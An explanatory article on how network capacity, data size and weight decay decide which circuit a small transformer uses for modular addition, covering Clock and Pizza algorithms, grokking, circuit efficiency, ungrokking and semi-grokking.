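# How added capacity can change which circuit a neural network uses

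## What it means for two circuits to compete inside one network

A neural network can often solve the same task by several different procedures, and which one it ends up using can depend on its size. One explanation is that the procedures compete during training. On this account, the resources each procedure needs and the speed at which the network learns it change at different rates as the network grows, and at some size one procedure overtakes another. Most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can work out what the trained network computes.

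One example is addition modulo 59, where a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, for a total of 3,481 possible questions. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many small transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) on this task. One network, 128 units wide, uses the Clock method, which places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Another of the same design, but 1,024 units wide, uses the Pizza method, which averages the two points and finds the answer from where the midpoint falls. Both networks are perfectly accurate, but they differ in how much the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, the narrow network measures 0.85 and the wide one 0.156. Zhong and colleagues needed several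 tries to get the wide Pizza network, so width alone did not determine the method.

### Circuits, algorithms and scores

A circuit is the part of a network's computation that carries out one identifiable procedure from input to output. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) similarly restrict the term and note that many circuits can implement the same algorithm. Each circuit implements its algorithm in particular weights. A memorising circuit stores the training answers individually and fails on inputs outside the training data. A generalising circuit computes the underlying rule, so it also works on those inputs.

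Whether two circuits count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of a single abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On their account, each neuron in the networks responds to a regularly spaced group of possible answers, and the right answer lies where the groups overlap. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which a programmer can write with a linked list or with a queue. Even if they are right, the measured difference between the two networks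 above remains, and a move from one to the other would still be a mechanism switch, meaning a change in which circuit produces the behaviour. The problem hardly arises with memorising and generalising circuits, because the two give different answers on unseen inputs.

A classification network produces one score, or logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −log *p* over the examples, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A network that has learned nothing about addition modulo 113 gives each answer a probability of 1/113 and has a loss of about 4.73.

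Training can keep lowering the loss long after every answer is correct by making the logits larger, which a network usually does by making its weights larger. Suppose that on every question the right answer has a logit 5 points above each of the other 112. Accuracy is 100%, *p* is about 0.57 and the loss is about 0.56. With a lead of 10 points, accuracy is still 100%, but the loss is about 0.005.

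Weight decay counteracts this by adding a penalty proportional to *P*² to the loss, where the parameter norm *P* is the length of the vector of all the network's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the notation of Varma and colleagues, training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus α*P*²/2, where the constant α sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers compute the cross-entropy on the training data and separately on test data (also called held-out or validation data), which they keep out of training to check whether the network has learned more than its training examples.

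"Competition" is a metaphor for what happens when two circuits contribute to the same logits. In a simplified model, Varma and colleagues write each logit as *w*<sub>G</sub>*o*<sub>G</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*o*<sub>M</sub>, where *o*<sub>G</sub> and *o*<sub>M</sub> are the scores from a generalising and a memorising circuit, and training adjusts the strengths *w*<sub>G</sub> and *w*<sub>M</sub>. On the training data, both circuits raise the right answer's logit, so either can reduce the loss. Once one has done so, little loss remains to strengthen the other, while weight decay keeps shrinking both. A circuit can end up stronger because the network learns it sooner, or because it is more efficient, producing a given logit from a smaller parameter norm. Both circuits can also remain, at unequal strengths.

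### Three measures of capacity

Capacity is how much a network can represent or store, and researchers measure it in at least three ways. Width is the number of units in the internal representation at each layer, and parameter count is the number of adjustable weights. Researchers also measure capacity empirically, by testing how many bits of random labels the network can fit.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, give all three for one family of two-layer transformers, so readers can convert between them. The widths *d* range from 10 to 1,000, and a network for arithmetic modulo *p* has 32*d*² + (2*p* + 9)*d* parameters. At *p* = 113, the narrowest network has 5,550 parameters and the widest has about 32 million, so a network 100 times wider has nearly 6,000 times as many parameters.

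To measure storage in bits, Song and Ye replaced the arithmetic with random inputs and random labels, following a method of Morris and colleagues. Random labels follow no rule, so a network can fit them only by storing them. With 115 possible labels (113 numbers and two special symbols), each label carries log₂ 115, or about 6.85, bits. The number of bits stored for an example is 6.85 plus log₂ of the probability that the trained network gives to its label. This number is zero for a uniform guess and 6.85 for a certain and correct answer. Song and Ye summed the bits stored across each dataset, for datasets of increasing size, and took the maximum, which grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter.

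That constant can be used to estimate how large a network must be to memorize its task. Half of the division table modulo 113 is 6,328 examples. Storing every answer separately would take about 43,000 bits, and so about 55,000 parameters, which in this family means a width of about 38. This estimate is rough because Song and Ye measured the constant on widths from 10 to 22 with two random seeds each, using one architecture and one training procedure. The constant also reflects only what training achieved, so the architecture might be able to hold more.

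### Modular addition as a test task, and grokking

The standard version of the task uses the modulus 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 input pairs. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 7 comes after 6, and has to fill in the missing entries of a table. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. The task is convenient because the complete set of questions is small enough to check, the correct rule is known, and a small network has room either to store the training answers or to learn the rule. It is also much tidier than most of what large networks learn.

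Grokking is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported it in small transformers trained on tables of binary operations. In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table for training, training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 optimisation steps, but held-out accuracy barely moved until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. That run had no weight decay, although in other experiments adding it more than halved the number of examples needed to generalise, compared with most other interventions. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and could also remove it from arithmetic ones.

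### Three axes along which a switch can happen

The mechanism a network uses can change with training time, dataset size or capacity, and experiments usually vary one of these while holding the others fixed.

In grokking, a single network trained on one dataset switches circuits during training. Nanda and colleagues divided this process into three phases. The network first memorises the training data, then forms a generalising circuit while test accuracy is still poor, and finally loses the memorising components under weight decay. In their main experiment, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% in the last phase, after about 10,000 passes through the data.

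Varma and colleagues studied the effect of dataset size. A memorising circuit must store more with every added example, while a generalising circuit does not, so the amount of data can determine which is more efficient. Their results confirm that circuits compete, but they don't show the effect of capacity because all their transformers were 128 units wide. Song and Ye compared networks of different widths on the same data.

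More training, more data and more parameters do not necessarily have the same effect on which circuit a network uses. In a network with normal attention (the component of a transformer that combines information from different input positions), Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that gradually faded as training went on. Widening the network while holding the attention setting fixed, however, favours Pizza over Clock. The training-time observation comes from a single network, but that is enough to show that the effects can differ.

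### The argument in four premises

The claim that added capacity can change which circuit a network uses, by way of competition, rests on four premises:

1. Several circuits fit the same training data.
2. Training favours the circuit that is cheaper or that the network learns faster.
3. Costs or speeds change with capacity at different rates, so their order can reverse.
4. Loss and accuracy need not show the reversal.

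Premise 1 is easy to accept for modular addition, because a stored table fits the training data and so does the rule, which has at least two versions, Clock and Pizza. It is less clear how far the premise extends beyond this task. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation of grokking depends on there being two well-separated groups of circuits, with none in between. A language model uses many families of circuits at once, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and each contributes part of its performance.

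Premise 2 joins two claims, one about learning speed and one about efficiency, that can favour different circuits. In grokking, the network learns the memorising circuit faster but the generalising circuit is more efficient to maintain, which is why a single network passes through both. The efficiency claim also relies on weight decay, which was absent from the most famous grokking run. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and they speculate that gradient descent has a similar regularising effect of its own. That may well be so, but the efficiency claim is better supported where weight decay is present.

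The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because without it competition between circuits has no particular connection with size. The crossover capacity is the capacity at which one circuit overtakes another, either as the circuit the network learns first or as the one it keeps at the end of training. Song and Ye have evidence of the first kind of crossover. As parameter count rises, the time needed to memorise falls more steeply than the time needed to generalise, so small networks generalise without delay and larger ones memorise first. But the larger networks that grok do generalise in the end, so evidence that the order of learning changes is not evidence that the final circuit changes, or vice versa.

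Premise 4 concerns silent switches, which leave loss and accuracy nearly unchanged on both training and held-out data. Grokking-type switches are visible on test data, because a memorising circuit fails there, so the premise needs separate evidence. The obvious candidates are the two networks that add modulo 59. Zhong and colleagues call the transition between Clock and Pizza "representational" because accuracy is perfect on both sides of it, but the losses may still differ. In the earlier example of a 5-point and a 10-point lead, two networks that answered every question correctly differed in loss by a factor of about a hundred.

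## Circuit efficiency and why weight decay prefers the cheaper circuit

Varma and colleagues proposed that weight decay favors the circuit that needs less parameter norm to produce the same logits. They used this idea to explain why a grokking network changes its method after it has already learned every training answer. With one accurate circuit, training settles where a little more norm would add as much to the weight-decay penalty as it takes off the cross-entropy. With two accurate circuits, training can also lower the total loss by shifting norm from the circuit that produces small logits for its norm to the one that produces large logits.

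### Measuring efficiency

A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces for a given parameter norm. This is hard to express as a single number because the ratio of logit to norm usually changes as the circuit's output grows. Varma and colleagues therefore rescale the circuits to produce the same average logit, and then compare their norms. *P*<sub>G</sub> is the norm of the generalising circuit at this standard output, and *P*<sub>M</sub> is that of the memorising circuit. The circuit with the lower norm is more efficient. The strengths *w*<sub>G</sub> and *w*<sub>M</sub> give each circuit's output as a multiple of the standard output.

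Another rule relates a circuit's strength to its norm. In a network with κ layers and no bias terms, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by *c*<sup>κ</sup>. With three layers, for example, doubling the weights makes the output eight times larger. A circuit at strength *w* therefore needs a norm of *w*<sup>1/κ</sup>*P* and adds *w*<sup>2/κ</sup>*P*² to the squared norm. Varma and colleagues use this rule in their model but let κ be any positive number.

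### Three ingredients and a simulation

Varma and colleagues explain grokking with three ingredients: a generalising circuit exists alongside the memorising one, it is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. To check that these are enough, they built a simulation with 113 possible answers in which both circuits are fixed lookup tables. On a training question, both tables give the right answer a score of 1. On a test question, the generalising table still gives the right answer a 1, but the memorising table gives a 1 to a wrong answer. Training adjusts only the strengths of the two tables.

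Each circuit's strength is the product of two subweights, which lets the experimenters set the speed of learning. The gradient on one subweight is proportional to the size of the other, so a circuit whose subweights are both small grows slowly at first, then accelerates. One subweight of each circuit starts at 0, so all the logits start at 0. The other starts at 1 for the memorising circuit and 0.005 for the generalising circuit, so the initial gradient on the zero subweight is 200 times larger for the memorising circuit. The norms are *P*<sub>G</sub> = 1 and *P*<sub>M</sub> = 2, with κ = 1.2 and a weight-decay strength α of 0.005.

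With these settings the simulation groks. The memorising circuit grows quickly, while the generalising circuit becomes noticeable only around step 2,500. The generalising circuit then takes over, and the test loss drops late as the total norm falls. When Varma and colleagues raised *P*<sub>G</sub> to 4, making the generalising circuit the less efficient one, it never took hold and the test loss stayed high. When they kept *P*<sub>G</sub> at 1 but started both circuits with the same subweights, the test loss fell together with the training loss. So efficiency determines whether the network generalises, and the generalising circuit's slow learning explains the delay.

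The simulation checks the logic of the explanation, and Varma and colleagues say it is not a quantitative prediction about real networks. They built the generalising circuit's slow learning into the simulation by hand. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma suggested a reason for the slow learning, which he credited to a blog post by other researchers. A network can memorise answers one at a time, and each is useful by itself, but a generalising circuit has several parts that are of little use until all are in place. He also said that the slow learning remains largely unexplained.

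A real network shows a similar sequence. Varma and colleagues followed one randomly chosen run on addition modulo 113. They split the network's logits into a part with the wave pattern that the generalising algorithm produces and a remainder, which they attributed to memorisation. By step 200, the network had learned all its training answers and its norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the generalising circuit gave the right answer a higher logit than the memorising circuit did. Test loss began to fall only at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The split is imperfect because both circuits raise the same logits on training questions, and it tends to overstate the generalising circuit's share.

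### How weight decay divides the output

The simulation's final state can be worked out by hand. Both circuits give identical logits on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on the total *w*<sub>G</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>. For a fixed total, the best division is the one that minimises

*P*<sub>G</sub>² *w*<sub>G</sub><sup>2/κ</sup> + *P*<sub>M</sub>² *w*<sub>M</sub><sup>2/κ</sup>.

If κ is below 2, the exponent 2/κ is above 1 and each extra unit of output from a circuit costs more than the last. Shifting output from one circuit to the other stops paying when the next unit costs the same from both, which happens when

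*w*<sub>G</sub>/*w*<sub>M</sub> = (*P*<sub>M</sub>/*P*<sub>G</sub>)<sup>2κ/(2−κ)</sup>.

With κ = 1.2 the exponent is 2.4/0.8, or 3, and the norms differ by a factor of 2, so the generalising circuit is 8 times as strong as the memorising one. For a total of 9, producing 8 units by generalising and 1 by memorising gives a weight decay penalty of 32 + 4 = 36. The penalty is about 38.9 if the network produces all 9 by generalising, and about 156 if it produces all 9 by memorising. Keeping a little memorisation minimises the penalty because the first unit from a circuit adds little, even when producing the whole total with that circuit would add a lot. In the version with *P*<sub>G</sub> = 4, the formula gives the generalising circuit an eighth of the memorising circuit's strength, which is too little to correct the test answers.

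The leftover memorisation has little effect on measured performance. On a test question in the 8-to-1 mixture, the right answer has a logit of 8 and the memorised wrong answer has a logit of 1, so accuracy is perfect. The test loss is about 0.037 and the training loss about 0.014. In the AXRP interview, Varma made the general prediction that if κ is small enough, some memorisation should remain even with plenty of data, leaving a small gap between training and test performance. He said that such a gap does occur, though other things could also cause it.

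If κ is above 2, each extra unit of output from a circuit adds less weight penalty than the last, so the penalty is lowest when one circuit produces all the output. Take κ = 4, where the penalty rises with the square root of the circuit's strength. A total output of 9 then has a penalty of 3 from the generalising circuit alone, 12 from the memorising circuit alone, and about 6.8 from a mixture of 8 units from the generalising circuit and 1 from the memorising circuit. Generalising alone is best, but a network that starts from pure memorisation cannot reach it by small improvements, because moving the first unit to the generalising circuit raises the penalty from 12 to about 12.3. Both pure states are local minima, meaning that any small change increases the loss, even though one has a much higher loss than the other.

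Varma and colleagues prove a matching result in their appendix. For any number of circuits that give identical logits on the training data, the lowest-loss solution is the mixture above when κ is below 2, and only the most efficient circuit survives when κ is 2 or more. Their theorem covers only the lowest-loss solution, but the weight-decay penalty formula shows that a network can get stuck in the less efficient circuit when κ is strictly above 2. At exactly 2, each unit of output from a given circuit adds the same penalty, so the more efficient circuit takes over completely and there is no barrier on the way.

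### Gradual and abrupt switches as capacity grows

None of this mentions capacity yet, because *P*<sub>G</sub> and *P*<sub>M</sub> are constants in the model. But suppose that widening a network gradually changes the ratio of the two norms, so that the memorising circuit goes from 10% cheaper than the generalising circuit to 10% more expensive. The formula gives the generalising circuit's share of the total output before and after:

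| κ | Share when *P*<sub>M</sub>/*P*<sub>G</sub> = 0.9 | Share when *P*<sub>M</sub>/*P*<sub>G</sub> = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 42% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 64% |
| 1.9 | 2% | 97% |
| 2 or more (lowest-loss solution) | 0% | 100% |

The same smooth change in efficiency can therefore produce a slight change in the mixture or a nearly complete switch. Above 2, the result can also depend on where training starts. A network that memorises first might keep memorising well beyond the capacity at which generalising became more efficient, while another network of the same size might switch to generalising because it had a more favourable initialisation. Researchers would then find different crossover capacities with different random seeds. The effect would be hard to trace in a single network, because an experimenter can give a trained network less data but, as Varma remarked in the interview, it is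 not obvious how to change its size.

There are good reasons not to take these percentages literally. In an online discussion of the paper by Varma and colleagues, a co-author wrote that they had expected real circuits to obey the power law between norm and logits, but that almost all their evidence seemed to contradict it. The co-author acknowledged that the measurements might be at fault, because they used memorising networks trained on random labels, which might differ from the memorising circuit in a network that groks. Either way, a network's number of layers is not a reliable basis for inferring κ and predicting an abrupt switch. The co-author also said that they had not investigated the effect of parameter count, and guessed that it would change the quantities but mostly not the kinds of behaviour.

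The model also assumes that the two circuits stay separate until their logits are added, which Varma called "completely unrealistic". In trained networks, memorisation and generalisation share many weights, far more than chance would produce. A real network can also strengthen a circuit by building a second copy, if it has room, instead of enlarging the circuit's weights. Varma said that weight decay penalises copying less, which is true in the model when κ is below 2. With κ = 1.2, doubling a circuit's output by enlarging its weights multiplies its squared norm by about 3.2, but adding a copy only doubles it. Capacity can therefore directly change the weight decay penalty for a given output, since a wide network has room for more copies, and more copies of a compact circuit than of a bulky one.

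### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay is supposed to select the more efficient circuit, but networks sometimes grok without it. How often they do so varies a good deal. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network of about 12,000 parameters learning addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with a decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0. For addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five runs without weight decay generalised within 15,000 passes through the data. Every run with a nonzero decay of up to 0.003 did, and at 0.01 the networks failed even to fit the training set. Some of the failures might have generalised with more training. Weight decay evidently has a large effect on grokking in these small networks, and too much of it prevents them from learning at all.

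Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a regularising effect. This would add to the effect of weight decay, and the two together would determine how fast the network switches circuits. That would explain why grokking gets slower as weight decay gets weaker but still happens without it. The guess is reasonable, but hard to test until someone specifies the effect of gradient descent. Another proposal is that the network first fits the data with almost fixed internal features and learns better ones later, which requires no explicit or implicit penalty.

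*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives an example simple enough to solve. Each input has one core feature, which is the correct label (1 or −1) multiplied by a small number ε, and many nuisance features, which are random and carry no information about the label. The model multiplies the core feature by a product of two weights, *uv*, and each nuisance feature by a single weight. It quickly memorises accidental correlations between the nuisance features and the training labels, but takes a time proportional to 1/ε to learn the core feature. If there are fewer nuisance features than examples, memorisation leaves some training error that the core feature can remove. This remaining error eventually leads the model to learn the core feature, even without weight decay to favour a more efficient circuit.

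Weight decay can even do harm in this model by shrinking the core feature's contribution. At the optimum, that contribution is 1 − λ/(ε*q*), or zero if that is negative, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and *q* is the share of the labels that the nuisance features leave unexplained. With 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to eliminate the core feature.

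That differs from the two-circuit simulation, where α cancels out of the ratio of the two strengths, because here the two weight-decay penalties grow at different rates. The smallest *u*² + *v*² that gives a certain product is proportional to the product itself, so the core feature's penalty grows linearly, as it does at κ = 2. A nuisance weight's penalty grows with its square, as at κ = 1, so the first small amount of memorisation adds almost no penalty, unlike the first small amount of the core feature. Varma and colleagues gave both circuits the same κ. If real circuits differ in this respect, the strength of weight decay could change which one dominates, as well as how soon.

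Weight decay may also matter for a reason unrelated to efficiency. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes some failures to generalise to rounding errors. When the logits become very large, the small remaining loss rounds to zero and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small. The paper also found that networks that grok modular addition without weight decay concentrate on a few frequencies, much as networks with weight decay do, although it calls these results "very superficial". If they hold up, the generalising circuit can develop its characteristic structure without weight decay.

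### Whether the norm has to fall

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) has perhaps the simplest example of a falling norm that produces generalisation. A model with two weights predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. From a starting point of (−1, 1), gradient descent on the error leads to roughly (0, 2), which fits the example but gives 2 for 3 + 1. Weight decay then moves the weights along the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, where the training error stays close to zero, to about (1, 1), which adds correctly. The squared norm falls from 4 to 2. This supports the claim that weight decay alone can drive late generalisation. But the model has no two distinct circuits, because it passes through every solution in between. A late fall in test loss is therefore not by itself evidence of competition between circuits.

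In larger networks trained with weight decay, the norm usually does fall. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 runs, and 14 of them had a real delay between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation, with a median ratio of 0.42. The speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would generalise, but the norm at memorisation did not.

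In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalised when the weight norm reached about 54.6. They then repeated the training but, from some point after memorisation, rescaled all the weights at every step to keep the norm constant. The networks generalised at every norm tried, in a median of 1,492 steps at 0.85 times the usual norm, 4,077 at the usual norm, 13,426 at 1.15 times and 27,925 at 1.3 times. Under an earlier limit of 20,000 steps, networks at the highest norm had appeared not to generalise at all.

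The networks switched even though the penalty could not fall, which is compatible with an explanation based on efficiency. When the norm is fixed, moving norm to the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and therefore a lower cross-entropy. A falling norm is common when networks switch, but the switch doesn't require it. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), modular arithmetic networks generalised without weight decay while their norm rose continuously. This refutes the claim that the norm must decrease, but the generalising circuit could still have been producing more logit per unit of norm. Truong and colleagues' result comes from a single preprint and needs replication by others.

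A related theory is harder to reconcile with the data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay that grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the norms of the memorising and generalising solutions, so the delay should shrink as the two norms approach each other. Memorising fewer training examples requires a smaller norm, so the norms should get closer as the dataset shrinks. But Power and colleagues found that grokking takes much longer on smaller datasets. Varma and colleagues list this steep rise among the puzzles that their own theory does not solve.

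*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) provides a little evidence on network size. It recorded the root-mean-square weight of six networks when they grokked. The five networks of width 512 averaged 0.0219, despite differences in architecture and activation function, while the one of width 256 had 0.0695. The study interprets this to mean that width sets the norm at which the generalising solution becomes accessible. The evidence is at most suggestive, because each network was run only once and only one was narrow.

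### Other norms and other costs

Weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm, but other penalties can also cause grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with either an ℓ1 or a nuclear norm penalty. The ℓ1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' absolute values and favours solutions with many zeros. The nuclear norm penalty uses the sum of a weight matrix's singular values and favours matrices of low rank. Both produced grokking, with a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. With the ℓ1 penalty, the Euclidean norm rose while the network generalised. In the simpler problem of recovering a vector with few nonzero entries, the ℓ1 penalty worked and the Euclidean one did not, whatever the scale of the initial weights.

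A penalty therefore has to favor the kind of simplicity that the correct solution has. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) proves that, in a simple estimation problem, the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly can recover the true signal exactly or fail completely, depending on which norm is used. In practice the ℓ1 penalty isn't reliable either, and *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* notes earlier failures to obtain grokking with it in transformers.

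The theorem of Varma and colleagues covers penalties on the *q*th power of the weights, where *q* is 2 for weight decay and 1 for ℓ1. The network uses a mixture of circuits when κ is below *q* and a single circuit when κ is above it. With an ℓ1 penalty, the simulation's κ of 1.2 would be above *q*, so the network would use only the more efficient circuit. Whether a switch is gradual or abrupt therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the circuits.

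The norm of the weights is sometimes the wrong measure of a circuit's efficiency, because it can include weights whose size matters little. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales the internal signals to a standard size, so enlarging the weights before it has little effect on the output. When Truong and colleagues added layer normalisation to a small attention model, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its usual value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the delay rose steeply with the norm.

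The definition of efficiency also assumes that each circuit gets every training example right. If a circuit is right on only 60% of the examples, strengthening it lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others, and how much it helps depends on what the other circuits are doing. There is then no fixed output at which to compare norms. Varma and colleagues concede that efficiency is less well defined for language models for this reason, though they expect the general idea to carry over. One could measure how much the loss falls for a small increase in a circuit's norm, given the rest of the network, but that number would change throughout training, so there would no longer be a simple ordering of circuits by efficiency.

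Varma and colleagues also acknowledge that networks face constraints other than norm, including limited room in their internal representations and interference between circuits. In the AXRP interview, Varma suggested that a circuit might also count as efficient if it needed fewer parameters or kept working when other circuits interfered with it. These kinds of efficiency depend on capacity more directly than norm does. A circuit with a small norm spread over many units may not fit in a narrow network, which would then use a more compact circuit with a larger norm. Widening the network could make it switch to the smaller-norm circuit without any change in either circuit's norm.

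## Critical dataset size, ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varying the amount of training data is a good way to test whether networks switch circuits when relative efficiency changes, because adding examples should make a memorising circuit less efficient without changing the efficiency of a generalising one. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this idea before testing them, which makes their evidence stronger than if they had fitted an explanation to known results.

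### Why more data makes memorising expensive

If one network is trained with weight decay on *D* examples and another on the same examples plus one more, the second can't on average be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would also have a lower total loss on the original *D* examples, and training on those would have produced it. If the first network already classifies the extra example correctly, adding it changes very little. If not, correcting the error requires additional parameter norm. A generalising circuit gets every new example right, so its norm at a given output, *P*<sub>G</sub>, should stay the same however much data there is, whereas a memorising circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so *P*<sub>M</sub> should keep rising.

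With very few examples, say fewer than five, storing the answers is presumably more efficient than building a circuit that can add, so the two circuits' efficiency curves should cross as the dataset grows. The critical dataset size, *D*<sub>crit</sub>, is the number of training examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the memorising circuit below this size and the generalising circuit above it. Varma and colleagues point out that a crossing isn't guaranteed, because a task with few possible inputs may run out of examples first.

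Suppose, for illustration, that each stored answer adds the same amount *c* to the squared norm of the memorising circuit, so that *P*<sub>M</sub>² = *cD*. The curves then cross at *D*<sub>crit</sub> = *P*<sub>G</sub>²/*c*, and the earlier formula for the strengths of the two circuits becomes

*w*<sub>G</sub>/*w*<sub>M</sub> = (*D*/*D*<sub>crit</sub>)<sup>κ/(2−κ)</sup>.

With κ = 1.2, as in the simulation, the exponent is 1.5. With this exponent, the generalising circuit produces 26% of the output at half the critical dataset size, 50% at the critical size and 74% at twice the critical size.

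The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in this formula. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, which lowers their total output and should speed up the switch, but it doesn't change which circuit has the smaller penalty. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted the same critical size for every nonzero weight decay. Their prediction assumes that both circuits have the same κ.

### Measuring the two curves

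To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They used one-layer transformers with a width of 128 and four attention heads, trained on addition modulo 113 with the whole training set in every update. They isolated memorisation by giving the training questions random answers, and assumed that the final network's entire norm belonged to the memorising circuit. They isolated generalisation by training on large datasets and keeping only networks with more than 95% of their logit norm in the trigonometric subspace, which contains the wave patterns that the generalising algorithm produces.

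Varma and colleagues trained networks with different random seeds, weight decays and dataset sizes, and recorded each network's parameter norm and its logit for the right answer. They sorted the runs into six groups by logit and looked at how the norm changed with dataset size within each group. As they had predicted, the norm needed for a given logit grew with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in the generalising ones.

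The measurements also varied a lot between seeds, perhaps because circuits that implement the same algorithm can differ in efficiency. In modular addition, for example, the generalising circuit uses a handful of frequencies, and some choices of frequency may be more efficient than others. Memorising networks had a much wider range of norms than generalising ones, and the most efficient of them were more efficient than the generalising networks. The flat curve comes from networks trained on large datasets, so extending it down to the critical size is an extrapolation, although a plausible one.

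*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) provides separate evidence that memorising gets harder with more data, measured in training steps instead of norm. It describes small transformers trained to fill in the score table of the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, a standard method for aligning two DNA sequences. Each answer ended with four random bits, which a network can only memorise. The networks took longer to learn these bits when the dataset was larger. With enough data, they learned the whole table, which follows a rule, before the much shorter random suffix.

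### Ungrokking

Ungrokking is a network's return to memorisation after it has generalised. It should happen when training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size. The memorising circuit is then more efficient than the generalising one, so weight decay should gradually move norm back to it.

Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they generalised perfectly, then continued training each one on a subset. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten seeds per size. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero on the smallest subsets and settled between these values at intermediate sizes. The networks had earlier answered the test pairs correctly, and stopped doing so only because those pairs were no longer in the training data.

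Neural networks often lose old abilities when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ungrokking is a special case that needs no new examples, only the removal of old ones, and it comes with more specific predictions. It should set in around a particular dataset size, and the final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. In the modular addition experiment, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size for different weight decays almost coincide. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine more tasks in modular arithmetic and the composition of permutations, training for 100,000 further steps on the reduced data. Test accuracy fell in many of these, often to nearly 0%, and for most of them the transition again did not depend on weight decay. The exceptions may have needed more steps, or they may be real failures of the prediction.

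The networks from the modular addition sweep also show roughly how quickly the balance shifts. Varma and colleagues compared the logit that each circuit gave to the right answer, and the ratio of the generalising logit to the memorising one rose by about six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. In the illustration above, with κ = 1.2, going from 390 to 1,494 examples would raise the ratio by a factor of only 7.5. A millionfold rise would require a κ of about 1.8, or a memorising circuit whose norm rises faster than the illustration assumes. The measured ratio may also exaggerate the change, because it becomes enormous whenever the memorising logit is close to zero. I would not estimate κ from these data, but the shift is much steeper than the simulation suggests.

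### Semi-grokking

If κ is 2 or more, a network trained from random weights on a dataset close to the critical size should either grok fully or not at all. If κ is below 2, the mixture of two similarly strong circuits could produce semi-grokking, which is delayed generalisation that stops at partial test accuracy.

Semi-grokking is hard to produce because grokking takes far longer on small datasets and the critical size differs from seed to seed. Test accuracy is also very sensitive to the balance between the circuits. In the simulation, it would jump from 0% to 100% as soon as *w*<sub>G</sub> exceeded *w*<sub>M</sub>. Partial accuracy is possible only if the balance differs between questions, as it presumably does in a real network.

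Varma and colleagues therefore trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. They hoped that some seeds would, by chance, have an unusually inefficient generalising circuit or an unusually efficient memorising one. At least 6 of the 200 runs showed clear semi-grokking at the end of training, including one that finished at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data, or went through several plateaus, before they generalised completely.

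One run with 1,532 examples reached a test accuracy of about 55% after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the network's norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had developed a more efficient generalising circuit that took longer to learn. They also guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would have generalised fully with more training. The 6 clear cases are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear, because an experiment that ends during a plateau can't show whether the plateau is permanent.

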